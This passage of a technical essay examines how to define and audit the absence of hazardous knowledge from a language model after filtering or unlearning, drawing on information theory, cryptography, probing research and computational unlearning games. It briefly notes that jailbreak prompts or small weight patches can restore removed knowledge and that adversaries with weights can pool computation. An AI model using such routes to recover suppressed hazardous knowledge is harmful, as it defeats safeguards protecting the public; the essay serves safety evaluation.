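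Glukhov and colleagues object instead that mutual information counts any change in the adversary's beliefs. If a model convinces an adversary of a wrong answer, mutual information may be large even though the adversary has learned nothing dangerous. They therefore count only changes in belief about the forbidden answers.

### Worst-case measures

Limiting the worst-case leakage instead of the average cannot make zero any easier to reach. Calmon and colleagues point out that the condition for perfect privacy is the same for every measure that is zero exactly when two variables are independent. The choice of measure matters only for leakage above zero.

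Glukhov and colleagues limit the leakage for the worst combination of an adversary's prior beliefs and questions, but they still average over the responses the model might give. To illustrate how a developer could meet their limit, they propose a rule that, like the earlier gamble, returns the model's real response with some probability and an empty one otherwise.

To exclude the gamble, a measure has to apply to each possible set of weights separately. One option is to limit the factor by which any set of weights can raise the probability of any answer. The odd-or-even detail doubles the probability of each protocol that fits it. The failed run multiplies the probability of the right protocol by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so any sensible limit would rule it out.

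Asoodeh and colleagues discuss a stricter rule, *local differential privacy*. Applied to weights, it requires that no set of weights be more than e^ε times as probable under one answer to the target as under another. This excludes the failed run, but also the odd-or-even detail, because weights that encode "odd" are impossible when the number of steps is even. It would also forbid the solubility tables, however large ε is, because they rule out 12 of the 16 combinations.

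Harmless facts can also leak a lot in the worst case, even if none of them rules out an answer. A fact that agrees with the target 60% of the time is 1.5 times as probable under one answer as under the other. If all 100 such facts favor the same answer, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. They would all favor the right answer only about once in 10²² cases, but a worst-case limit must cover that case.

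Another option is maximal correlation, the strongest correlation possible between a number computed from the secret and a number computed from the publication. It ranges from 0 to 1. Calmon and colleagues prove that it limits how much better than blind guessing anyone can do on any question about the secret, including questions about small details. Asoodeh and colleagues recommend it for a similar reason. But in the protocol example, maximal correlation is lower for the riskier of the two procedures.

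| Measure | Whole protocol, in one run out of 1,000 | One trivial detail, in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Largest factor by which any weights raise an answer's probability | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.03 | 1 |
| Chance of guessing the whole protocol | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹ |

Maximal correlation is 1 for the trivial detail because the weights always determine the answer to one question about the protocol. It is low for the failed run because such runs are rare.

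Limiting the largest factor works best in this example, but the limit can only be set so low. If a reader can recover the benign facts from the weights, some weights must raise the probability of an answer by at least as much as those facts do. The solubility tables make the right combination four times as probable, so a developer who keeps them must allow a factor of at least 4. If the benign facts fully determine the target, the limit must be loose enough to allow full disclosure. Every measure in the table also assumes an adversary with unlimited computation, so a fact that would take centuries to derive from the weights counts as much as one written there plainly.

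## Why information without computation is not knowledge

A developer whose model has to keep the benign facts might object that an audit should not count what those facts already imply. The natural repair is to subtract it and require

I(T;W|B) = 0

By this definition, the target is absent if the weights add no information about it for a reader who already has the benign facts. Golatkar and colleagues similarly counted only the information that the retained images do not supply in their work on image classifiers. If a reader can recover all of B from the weights, the new quantity equals I(T;W) − I(T;B), the information the model leaks above the unavoidable minimum.

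The repair works in the simplest version of the solvent example. The process runs under one of 16 combinations, and the solubility tables narrow these to four. A model trained on perfectly filtered text adds nothing for a reader who has the tables, so it passes. A model also trained on the recipe narrows the four combinations to one, adding 2 bits, so it fails.

The trouble starts when the benign facts reveal more. Written out, the new quantity is

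I(T;W|B) = H(T|B) − H(T|W,B)

Uncertainty is never negative, so this quantity can't exceed H(T|B), the uncertainty that remains given the benign facts. Once B includes the temperatures at which the ingredients break down, only one combination is possible, so H(T|B) is zero. This quantity is then zero for every model, including one that prints the right combination whenever asked.

The limit on what a model can add, H(T|B), falls gradually as the benign facts reveal more of the answer. If they make the answer to a yes-or-no question 99% certain, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, so a model that states the answer outright adds at most 0.08 bits. The developer also partly decides which facts count as benign, and adding facts to that list can never raise H(T|B). By declaring all of published chemistry benign, a developer could get almost any chemical model to pass the test without changing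 its weights.

If Dirac was right that a few equations and constants settle every chemical question, a reader who has them and can compute without limit has no uncertainty about the solvent, the temperature or anything else about the process that the laws determine. No model can reduce that uncertainty further, so every model passes the test. The test can distinguish between models only on facts that depend on historical accident, such as a laboratory's code name or a particular gene sequence.

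### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models both store the solubility data and the breakdown temperatures. One was trained on filtered text and has never combined the two. The other was trained on the recipe and prints the answer on request. The table shows how much information each model adds about the answer, depending on what the reader already knew.

| What the reader already knows | Filtered model | Model that prints the answer |
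|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| The solubility tables | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The tables and the breakdown temperatures | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The two scores match in every row because an ideal reasoner given either weight file has no uncertainty left about the answer. The choice of reader only determines whether both models fail or both pass. If an auditor assumes an ignorant reader, every model that keeps the benign facts fails, and if the auditor assumes a fully informed reader, every model passes.

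In this example the identical scores do little harm, because anyone could combine the two sets of data in an afternoon. But the table would show the same scores if combining the data took all the world's computers a thousand years.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Morris and colleagues turned to Kolmogorov complexity because it involves no probabilities and so needs no prior. However, it measures only the length of the shortest program that prints a string, not how long that program takes to run.

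Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the rule that corresponds to the data-processing inequality. If a program f turns an input x into an output f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where K is the complexity and c is a constant. The output can therefore be only slightly more complex than the input and the program together, however much work went into it.

Suppose the target is a hundred-page laboratory protocol, and the reader knows the laws of physics. A short program could go through every possible text of that length, simulate a chemist following each one, and print the first that works. The program might fit on a few pages, so given the laws, the protocol counts as a few pages of information at most, even though no computer could finish the search.

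A program can undo any computation with the same brute-force search, trying every input until one gives the right output, so any computation is about as complex as its reverse. Multiplying two large primes and recovering them from the product therefore count as almost equally complex. Yet a computer can multiply the primes instantly, while if they are large enough, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a practical amount of time.

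An auditor also could not use this measure to certify that a long protocol remains complex for someone holding the model's weights. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every system of axioms has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. The same limit applies here because a proof that the protocol is complex given the weights would also prove that it is complex in itself.

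### A theorem and its axioms

Mathematics has clear examples of information without knowledge. In the 1630s Pierre de Fermat wrote that no cube is the sum of two cubes of positive whole numbers, and that the same holds for all higher powers. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in 1994. Yet the statement follows from axioms that mathematicians accept, so its truth was never uncertain to a reader with those axioms and unlimited time. By the conditional measure, the proof added no information. By Kolmogorov complexity it added very little, because a short program could find a proof by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one.

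The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. Formal theories of knowledge usually imply that people know every consequence of what they know, so nobody could learn anything by thinking. Levi avoided this by treating the consequences as commitments, but that doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what an adversary can find out.

We can't describe what a person knows by listing facts and leaving out the difficult consequences. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out that most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out 40² − 3², but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so the list would have to both include and omit it. Similarly, a model might confirm the right reaction temperature when a user proposes it but fail to name it when asked.

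One way to resolve the contradiction is to think of knowledge as a method for answering a family of questions in a reasonable time. Someone can then have a fast method for multiplying numbers but none for factoring them. But the same question can belong to several families. Deciding whether 432,150 is composite is hard for someone who treats it like any other large number, but trivial for someone who notices that it ends in 0. The approach also works best when the questions in a family can grow without limit, because theorists can then study how quickly the work grows. A single hazardous step doesn't come with such a family, so someone would have to choose one.

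### An encrypted document

An encrypted file can hold nearly all the information in a document and still be useless to a reader without the key. Suppose a cipher with a 128-bit key encrypts a document that contains 100,000 bits of information. For someone who knows how the cipher works but lacks the key, at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the document remain, so the encrypted version carries at least 99,872 bits about it. (Shannon's perfect secrecy avoids this by using at least as many keys as there are possible messages.) If the document is in English, the encrypted version also carries most of the remaining 128 bits, because nearly every wrong key produces gibberish. But trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

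Suppose that a developer encrypts a weapons protocol in this way, stores the result in a weight file and destroys the key. I(T;W) is then close to the full length of the protocol. If the cipher is sound, the weights still don't help anyone recover the protocol.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses encryption to make the same point about language models. An encrypted document and its plain version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because the measure puts no limit on the reader's computation. The example was a reply in a dispute over what researchers learn by probing a model.

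### The dispute over probing

Researchers train probes to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a language model's internal representations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proposed that a probe estimates the mutual information between the representations and the property. A better probe gives a tighter estimate, so they recommended using the best probe one can train, contrary to the common advice to keep probes simple.

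They then proved a theorem that made the whole exercise look pointless. BERT, an early language model from Google, turns each sentence into a series of vectors. If no two sentences ever produce exactly the same vectors, which is a mild assumption, someone with unlimited computation could run BERT backwards and recover the sentence. By the data-processing inequality, the vectors can't carry more information about grammar than the sentence does. Because the sentence can be computed from the vectors, they can't carry less either. For any grammatical property G and sentence S,

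I(G;BERT(S)) = I(G;S)

Hewitt and colleagues note that arbitrarily giving every sentence its own serial number would score just as well on mutual information as a model's representations, so the measure can't distinguish a helpful representation from a useless one. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers could learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

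Real probes can fail to extract information that a model's vectors contain. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a simpler system that gives each word one vector whatever its context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. In six of the eleven languages tested, however, the estimate for BERT was lower, because the probes could not learn to extract all the information from limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but did not attempt one.

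Hewitt and colleagues responded that probes should not estimate mutual information. They count only the information that a chosen family of functions can extract, so processing can make information usable that was not usable before. To measure what a representation adds, they train one probe on a baseline, such as the word's vector without its context, and another on the baseline together with the representation, then compare the probes' performance.

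This is the same kind of subtraction as I(T;W|B), but it works because both probes have limited abilities. In ELMo, another early language model, ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 bits in the next. When the probes also had the baseline, the fall was only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent loss was information already available from the word itself. If the baseline had been the whole sentence and the probes had been unlimited, every layer would have added zero bits, since the model computes all of them from the sentence.

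Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped prove the original theorem, also revised their approach. Their 2021 paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measures how much information a reader with imperfect beliefs gains after seeing a limited amount of data. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure, so a representation can be more informative than the sentence it came from.

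Information can even be negative. In one of their examples, two quantities are independent, but the reader believes that they tend to match. Suppose each has two equally likely values. After learning one of them, the reader assigns a probability of two thirds to a match, although the two match only half the time. The reader's average surprise rises from 1 bit to 1.08 bits, so the observation provides −0.08 bits of information, while the ordinary mutual information is zero.

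This framework limits the reader's data and beliefs but not their computation. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, as data accumulate, the information available to a reader whose beliefs allow for the truth converges to ordinary mutual information. Such a reader could still decrypt the document without the key if they knew how the cipher worked.

### Knowledge as what one could not compute alone

Cryptographers had dealt with the encrypted document decades earlier. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) set out to build a cipher where anything someone can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form, they can also efficiently compute without it. This property later became known as semantic security. "Efficiently" means in polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

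Existing ciphers made it hard to recover a whole message, but Goldwasser and Micali objected that part of it might still be easy to recover. They mention a scheme for playing poker over the telephone that encrypted the cards but still let a player compute one bit of information about a hidden card. Similarly, preventing anyone from reconstructing the full text of a hazardous protocol would do little good if the crucial temperature were easy to recover.

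Their cipher encrypts one bit at a time, picking at random among many possible codes for each. A toy version uses the number 15, which is 3 × 5. A square number that shares no factor with 15 leaves a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 15. The sender encodes "yes" as 1 or 4, and "no" as 2 or 8, which are never the remainders of squares. A recipient who knows the factor 3 can tell the two apart by dividing the code by 3, which leaves a remainder of 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no".

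If 15 is replaced by the product of two very large primes, the recipient can still test the code quickly, but no efficient test is known for an outsider who doesn't know the primes. The public number and the code together determine the bit, so nothing is hidden in terms of mutual information. But Goldwasser and Micali prove that an adversary limited to polynomial time can't guess any property of the message noticeably better than from its prior probability. They call this a "polynomially bounded version of Shannon's perfect secrecy". The proof depends on the unproven assumption that the two kinds of number are hard to tell apart without the primes.

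A year later, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) turned this idea into an account of knowledge in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They contrast it with theories in which everyone has infinite computing power and so knows all the logical consequences of their information. They point out that scientists have bounded resources and study nature, which is already open to everyone. On their account, a message conveys knowledge if it contains the result of a computation that the recipient could not feasibly carry out. A string of random bits contains plenty of information but no knowledge, because the recipient could have generated one by tossing coins.

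To illustrate, they imagine a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out the same conversation unaided, the call would provide no knowledge. If the reporter could produce a realistic conversation only one time in four, the call might provide up to two bits of knowledge, though not necessarily useful ones.

The account gives sensible results where mutual information failed. A model that only combines two short tables provides practically no knowledge, because it saves the reader just an afternoon of work. A model that prints the result of a simulation too large for any computer provides a great deal. I(T;W|B) is zero in both cases. An encrypted protocol whose key no longer exists provides no knowledge, although I(T;W) is large.

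*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) developed the idea into zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without giving them anything else they could not have computed alone. Revealing the square root is the obvious way to prove that a number is the remainder of a square after division by a given number, but it discloses more than that fact.

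The guarantee must hold even against people who break the rules. In one example, a person checking a proof is supposed to send the prover specially prepared random numbers and learn which of them are remainders of squares. An honest checker learns nothing new, because they already know each answer from how they prepared the number. A cheat could send the number 42 instead and get an answer they may have had no efficient way to compute. How much knowledge an adversary gains from a set of answers therefore depends on both the questions they can choose and their computing power.

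### Information that computation creates

Finzi and colleagues return to the problem with modern machine learning in mind. They identify three principles that hold for both Shannon's measure and Kolmogorov complexity but seem to conflict with practice:

- Applying a fixed procedure to data cannot create information.
- The total information in data does not depend on the order in which someone reads it.
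- A model that learns to predict data can at best match the process that produced the data.

The paper's main counterexample to the first principle is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a learning procedure, both short. After thousands of hours on specialized processors, it played better than any human, and its weights took up megabytes. By the usual measures, those weights contain almost no information beyond the rules and the procedure, but they would be informative to a chess player who wanted to know which openings are strong.

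To account for such cases, Finzi and colleagues limit the observer's running time. They consider every program that can assign a probability to any possible dataset within the limit. Each program offers a way to compress the data, which is to write down the program and then encode the data with its probabilities, giving shorter codes to more probable data. They choose the program that makes the following total as small as possible:

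length of the program + average length of the encoded data

The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can usefully learn. The average length of the encoded data is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much still looks random to the same observer.

| Data | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
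| Alternating zeros and ones | Low | Low |
| Fair coin tosses | High | Low |
| Output of a secure pseudorandom generator | High | Low |
| Cellular automaton, rule 15 | Low | Low |
| Cellular automaton, rule 30 | High | Low |
| Cellular automaton, rule 54 | Medium | High |

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, an observer with unlimited computing power finds only 256 bits of uncertainty in the output, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that to a polynomial-time observer, the output of a secure generator looks almost completely random and contains hardly any structure to learn. The generator follows a fixed procedure, yet it has created information for that observer, though not of a useful kind.

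The cellular automata show that computation can also create structure. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a simple rule updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbors' states. Finzi and colleagues ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they improved slowly and steadily, as they learned more of the patterns the rule produces. All three rules are equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them.

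The order in which a model reads data also affects what it learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others with the position listed before the moves. Inferring the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. With enough computation, the models that saw the position first predicted the data less accurately but learned more structure. They were later better at judging which side was ahead, and about as good as the other models at chess puzzles.

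The third principle fails because predicting something can take more skill than producing it. The author of a murder mystery can pick the culprit before writing the first page, but a reader has to work out the name from the clues. A predictor with limited time may also need concepts that played no part in producing the data. On a longer version of the rule 54 task, models with little computation learned a growing collection of patterns and how they interact. Above a threshold, models that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because they had found the short rule and could apply it. The measured epiplexity then dropped.

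Chemistry as people practice it resembles a collection of patterns. Chemists learn about solvents, catalysts and families of reactions because they can't solve Dirac's equations for every flask. An observer who could solve them would find what chemists learn redundant, along with any hazardous procedure that the equations imply. Much of what a developer wants to remove from a model therefore counts as knowledge only because the model's users have limited computation.

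An auditor can't use epiplexity alone to determine whether a particular fact is missing. As Finzi and colleagues stress, it measures the amount of structure regardless of content, so a dataset about baking and one about nerve agents could have the same score. They estimate it by training neural networks, and the result depends on the time limit and how well the training goes. To apply the idea to a hazardous fact, someone has to specify the target, the reader's side information and the time limit.

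## Definitions that limit the adversary's computation

Cryptographers define the knowledge a message conveys as only what its recipient could not feasibly have computed alone. Absence can be defined similarly, so that a target is absent from a model if having the model barely helps people find the target with the effort available to them. Making this definition precise requires five choices.

| Choice | What it settles | In the solvent example |
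|---|---|---|
| Targets (T) | Which questions count, and how probable each answer is beforehand | Which of 16 equally likely combinations works |
| Side information (Z) | What the adversary has without the model | The solubility tables and the breakdown temperatures |
| Access | Whether the adversary has the full weights or only the model's answers | Full weights |
| Budget (t) | How much computation, data, questioning and time the adversary may use | One minute |
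| Tolerance (ε) | How large an advantage is acceptable | 5 percentage points |

The advantage at a budget s is the difference the model makes to the best adversary's chance of finding the target:

advantage(s) = P(success with W and Z) − P(success with Z alone)

Both probabilities assume the adversary makes the best possible use of the budget s. The target is absent at (t, ε) if advantage(s) ≤ ε for every s up to t, meaning that no adversary with a budget of at most t gains an advantage above ε over the best adversary of equal budget without the model. The adversary must choose a method before learning which answer is true. Otherwise the best method would always be a program that prints the right answer, and no model could improve on it.

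The word "advantage" comes from the games that cryptographers use to define security. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, apply it to deleted training examples. Their adversary sees a set of examples, either all deleted or all never used in training, and has to guess which. The model's score depends on how well the best efficient adversary does. A model retrained without the deleted examples gives every adversary an advantage of exactly zero, because averaging over all ways of dividing the data cancels any bias in the guesses. However, like other comparisons with a retrained model, the game measures the removal of documents rather than facts.

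### Two models that mutual information could not separate

A filtered model that stores the two sets of data about the solvents scored the same by mutual information as a model that prints the right combination. Their scores differ under a time limit. In one minute, someone who has the data can rule out the unsuitable solvents but not work through the temperatures, so they guess among four combinations and are right 25% of the time. With the model that prints the answer, they are always right, an advantage of 75 percentage points. The filtered model only repeats data they already have, so its advantage is about zero. If it could combine the data faster than they can, its reasoning would increase its advantage. That seems right, since the user would get the answer whether the model stored it or worked it out.

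An adversary with a whole afternoon finds the answer without any model, so both advantages are zero at that budget. The definition therefore covers every budget up to t. An auditor who thinks saving someone an afternoon is harmless can ignore the shorter budgets.

The encrypted protocol whose key the developer destroyed gives an advantage close to zero, because nobody can decrypt it with a realistic amount of computation. Benign facts that the adversary could have looked up also add no advantage, because they are part of the side information that both adversaries have.

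The choice of side information therefore needs as much scrutiny as the list of benign facts did. If it includes a website that publishes the recipe, every model passes. The same happens if the developer released the model's weights before applying unlearning, because the adversary can go back to the earlier release. In both cases the new model does add nothing, but an auditor told only that the target was absent would be misled.

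Access to the weights gives an adversary more than access to the answers, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model and read its answers. Adversaries limited to answers also differ in skill. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adversary trained on how one model tends to respond could infer private details in its prompt from harmless-looking answers, far better than a judge who only read the text. *V-information*, a related measure that Pimentel and Cotterell discuss, limits the family of functions that may extract the information instead of the number of steps.

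### Searching a trillion candidates

Suppose the benign facts determine the target, but the only way to find it is to check 2⁴⁰ candidates (about a trillion) one at a time, at one step per check. A model that keeps these facts leaks all 40 bits of the target, as measured by mutual information. But an adversary limited to 2³⁰ steps can check only one candidate in 1,024, so its chance of success is about 0.1%. That chance doubles each time the limit doubles, reaching 100% at 2⁴⁰ steps.

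The table gives the advantage of four models over an adversary who already has the benign facts.

| What the model adds | 2²⁰ steps | 2³⁰ steps | 2³⁹ steps | 2⁴⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 bit, which rules out half the candidates | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 bits, which leave 2³⁰ candidates | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% | 0 |
| The answer | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 50% | 0 |

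With a tolerance of 1%, the target is absent from the model that adds 1 bit if the adversary's budget is 2³⁰ steps, but not if it is 2³⁹. Ten bits are a quarter of the information in the target, but they are as useful as the whole answer to an adversary who can run 2³⁰ steps. Each leaked bit halves the remaining work, and how much that matters depends on how close the adversary already was to finishing.

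The time each step takes matters just as much. A computer that checks a billion candidates per second can check the whole list in about 18 minutes. If each check takes a day in the laboratory, one person would need almost three million years to do even 2³⁰ of them.

For mutual information, the data-processing inequality guaranteed that a perfectly filtered model holds no more about the target than its training data does. A weaker guarantee survives under a budget. Suppose training takes c steps, and the side information includes the filtered data. An adversary without the model could then train a copy and attack that instead, so c extra steps are always at least as good as having the model:

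P(success without the model, budget s + c) ≥ P(success with the model, budget s)

In the search example, c extra steps raise the chance of success by at most c/2⁴⁰. A model that took 2³⁰ steps to train therefore gives an advantage of at most 0.1%. But if training took 10²⁴ steps, or about 2⁸⁰, the limit is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. That much computation is more than enough to find the target during training, much as AlphaZero found strong openings from the rules of chess. The guarantee therefore depends on how much computation went into the model as well as on what the model read, and filtering controls only the reading.

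### A single fact

Probabilities of success require a range of possible answers. For one fixed text, such as a particular laboratory protocol, an auditor could use Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit instead:

Kᵗ(x|y) = length of the shortest program that prints x from y within t steps

One definition adds a time limit to the measure that Finzi and colleagues discuss. A program that searches through every possible text cannot finish within a realistic limit, so a hundred-page protocol no longer counts as only a few pages of information unless there is a fast way to derive it.

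What the model contributes would then be

Kᵗ(T|Z) − Kᵗ(T|W,Z)

If the model outputs the protocol on request, the second term is little more than the length of the request, so the difference is nearly the full length of the protocol. But the formula gives the wrong result for encrypted text, because the shortest program can include the key even if nobody has it. For a 100,000-bit document encrypted with a 128-bit key, the second term is only 128 bits plus the length of a short decryption routine, so the difference is almost 100,000 bits, as if anyone could read the document.

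The second term alone is a better measure, since it measures what the adversary still has to find. For the encrypted document, the adversary is missing a 128-bit key, which could take 2¹²⁸ attempts to find by blind search. In the search example, the adversary is missing the target's position on the list, which takes 40 bits to write down and up to 2⁴⁰ steps to find. An auditor could require, for example, at least 100 missing bits. This requirement works only for long targets, because a short one such as a founding year never takes more than a few bits to supply, however much has been removed from the model.

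### Computational unlearning

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, developed a definition of unlearning that limits the adversary's computation. They call it *computational unlearning* and express it as a game:

1. The adversary learns how training and unlearning work, and chooses the training data.
2. The developer trains a model on the data and gives it to the adversary.
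3. The adversary picks the examples to delete.
4. The developer makes two more models, one by unlearning those examples and one by retraining from scratch without them.
5. The adversary receives both in random order and guesses which is which.

The method passes if no efficient adversary can guess noticeably better than a coin toss. An adversary is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in a security parameter, a number that sets the scale of the whole system. As this parameter grows, the adversary's advantage over a coin toss must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of the parameter. The adversary receives the full weights in one version of the game and can only query the models in another, which is easier for the method to pass.

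At least one simple kind of model, the nearest-neighbour classifier, passes. It stores all its training examples and labels a new item by looking at the most similar ones, so deleting an example leaves exactly the classifier that retraining without it would have produced.

Neural networks are harder because their training involves chance. Brimhall and colleagues prove that if training is random, no deterministic unlearning method (one that always gives the same output for the same input) can pass. The adversary has the original model and knows the method, so they can run it and check whether the unlearned or the retrained model matches their result exactly. If training is deterministic, the adversary can retrain the model and compare, so the unlearned model must match the retrained one exactly. Several published methods, including some that offer certified removal, are deterministic and so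 can never pass when a network's training is random.

They also played the game with small image classifiers and four unlearning methods. The adversary guessed right more than 60% of the time regardless of how many images the developer deleted, and every time when the developer deleted a whole category. The adversary could identify some unlearned models because the usual test for traces of deleted images found fewer in them than in models that had never seen those images. It could identify others because they still behaved too much like the original model.

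Differential privacy adds enough random noise to hide the effect of any single training example. Brimhall and colleagues consider a developer who tries to pass by adding such noise to each answer and, when asked to delete something, returning the original model with fresh noise. The adversary may ask to delete all the data, which would leave a retrained model that has learned nothing. To pass, the original model's answers must look the same as that untrained model's, so the original model is useless. Weaker noise would be enough if the adversary could ask only a fixed number of questions, but they reject that option because the developer would need to retrain once the questions ran out. Their proof covers only noise added to answers, and they say that adding it during training might not have the same effect.

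Limiting the adversary's computation thus doesn't by itself make a definition achievable. The attack on deterministic methods takes one run of the method and a comparison of two files, which is possible under almost any limit on computation. The game is hard for the developer to win because the adversary has the original model and any difference between the models counts, even in the last digit of one weight. Obtaining a hazardous fact takes much more than spotting a difference. Brimhall and colleagues suggest relaxing the rules by permitting a small fixed advantage, as the tolerance ε does, or by withholding the original model from the adversary.

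Passing their game would not show that a hazardous fact was absent either, because, as they acknowledge, a model might infer some concepts without explicit training data.

Whether a useful model can meet the (t, ε) definition depends on the target. The limit on computation helps the developer when deriving the target from the benign facts requires more computation than t allows. When it requires less, the model can pass only if the adversary could have found those facts elsewhere. For example, a model that supplies the solubility tables to someone who could not otherwise get them still fails, because the rest of the derivation is so easy.

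### Work that someone else has done

If the weights hold zero information about a fact, the data-processing inequality guarantees that anything later computed from them alone also holds zero information about it. A definition that limits the adversary's computation gives no such guarantee. Suppose the weights contain a long protocol encrypted with a 40-bit key. An adversary with a budget of 2³⁰ steps has about one chance in a thousand of finding the key, so the protocol is absent at that budget with a tolerance of 1%. Then someone with a bigger computer tries all 2⁴⁰ keys and posts the right one online. The key is useless without the weights, but anyone who has them can now read the protocol, so the protocol has become present in the model even though the weights haven't changed.

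A prompt that gets past a model's training, or a small file of changes to the weights, can have the same effect. Finding one may take months of expensive work, but copying it takes seconds. Adversaries can also share the work. If 1,024 people with 2³⁰ steps each divide the list of keys between them, they are certain to find the right one. The budget t should therefore cover the combined computation of everyone who might pool their results, not just that of the typical user. Cryptographers often make a similar allowance. For example, the definition of a secure pseudorandom generator that Finzi and colleagues use lets the adversary use notes prepared in advance, with no limit on the work done to prepare them.

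One solved problem can also make the next one easier. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how OpenAI's model broke a message from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model was told only to try the unbroken messages on a website, and it picked one that seemed related to a message with a known solution. It guessed that a repeated place name from the solved message, Rosenow, also appeared in the unbroken one. It would have had no reason to try that name without the earlier solution. It then wrote an Enigma simulator and searched for settings that fitted the guess until it found the key.

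### The missing proofs

An auditor can show that a target is present with one attack that works, but proving that it is absent requires ruling out every procedure within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists call such a result a lower bound, and for most problems of practical interest they have only weak ones. In the search example, the chance of one in a thousand assumes that the only way to find the target is to check the candidates one by one. A chemist would rule out most of the candidates without checking them, and nobody can prove how many the best possible chemist could rule out.

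Cryptographers have the same problem. Finzi and colleagues mention that even the existence of secure pseudorandom generators is only a conjecture. Cryptographers assume that some mathematical problem is hard and prove that anyone who broke the system could also solve that problem. Their confidence in the assumption comes from experience. As Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

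The claim that a computationally limited adversary cannot recover an unlearned fact from a model's weights has much weaker support than the similar claim about encrypted data. Cryptographers choose problems that generations of mathematicians have failed to solve, and they design ciphers to leave no usable pattern. Training, by contrast, favors arrangements of the weights that make stored knowledge easy to use. Nobody has shown that recovering an unlearned fact from a language model would require solving one of those hard problems. Far fewer people have tried to break any one unlearned model than have tried to break the standard ciphers.

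Even problems that experts design to be hard can turn out to be easier than intended. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a candidate digital signature standard. HAWK's designers had intended one version to take about 2¹²⁸ operations to break. Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimate to at most 2¹⁰⁸, which makes that version about a million times easier, though still impractical, to break. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the secret key of a much smaller test version in under four hours on a 96-core server. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the discovery took about 60 hours of work and cost about $100,000.

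A sound hardness assumption may not be enough to make a design secure. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic designs and found eight designs that failed at their stated parameters or claims. Each flaw was in what the designers had built on the hard problem, not in the problem itself. For example, one scheme was meant to commit a sender to a single message, but the same commitment was valid for every possible message. Similarly, a hazardous step might be very hard to derive from ordinary chemistry but still be recoverable from a particular model's weights by some other route.

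Some designs remain unbroken, including AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's other attack in July sped up an earlier attack on a version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, but it remained impractical. Aumasson thinks the failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result. Such failures are good evidence of AES's security because so many capable people and machines have tried to break it. An auditor who is told that nobody has extracted a fact from a model should likewise ask how much effort went into trying.

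### One model of fixed size

Definitions that use polynomial time also have a weakness for auditors, because they describe what happens as a system grows without limit, while a finished model has one size. Anyone can break the toy cipher built on the number 15 by factoring 15 into 3 × 5, even though the cipher belongs to a family that is secure if a standard assumption holds.

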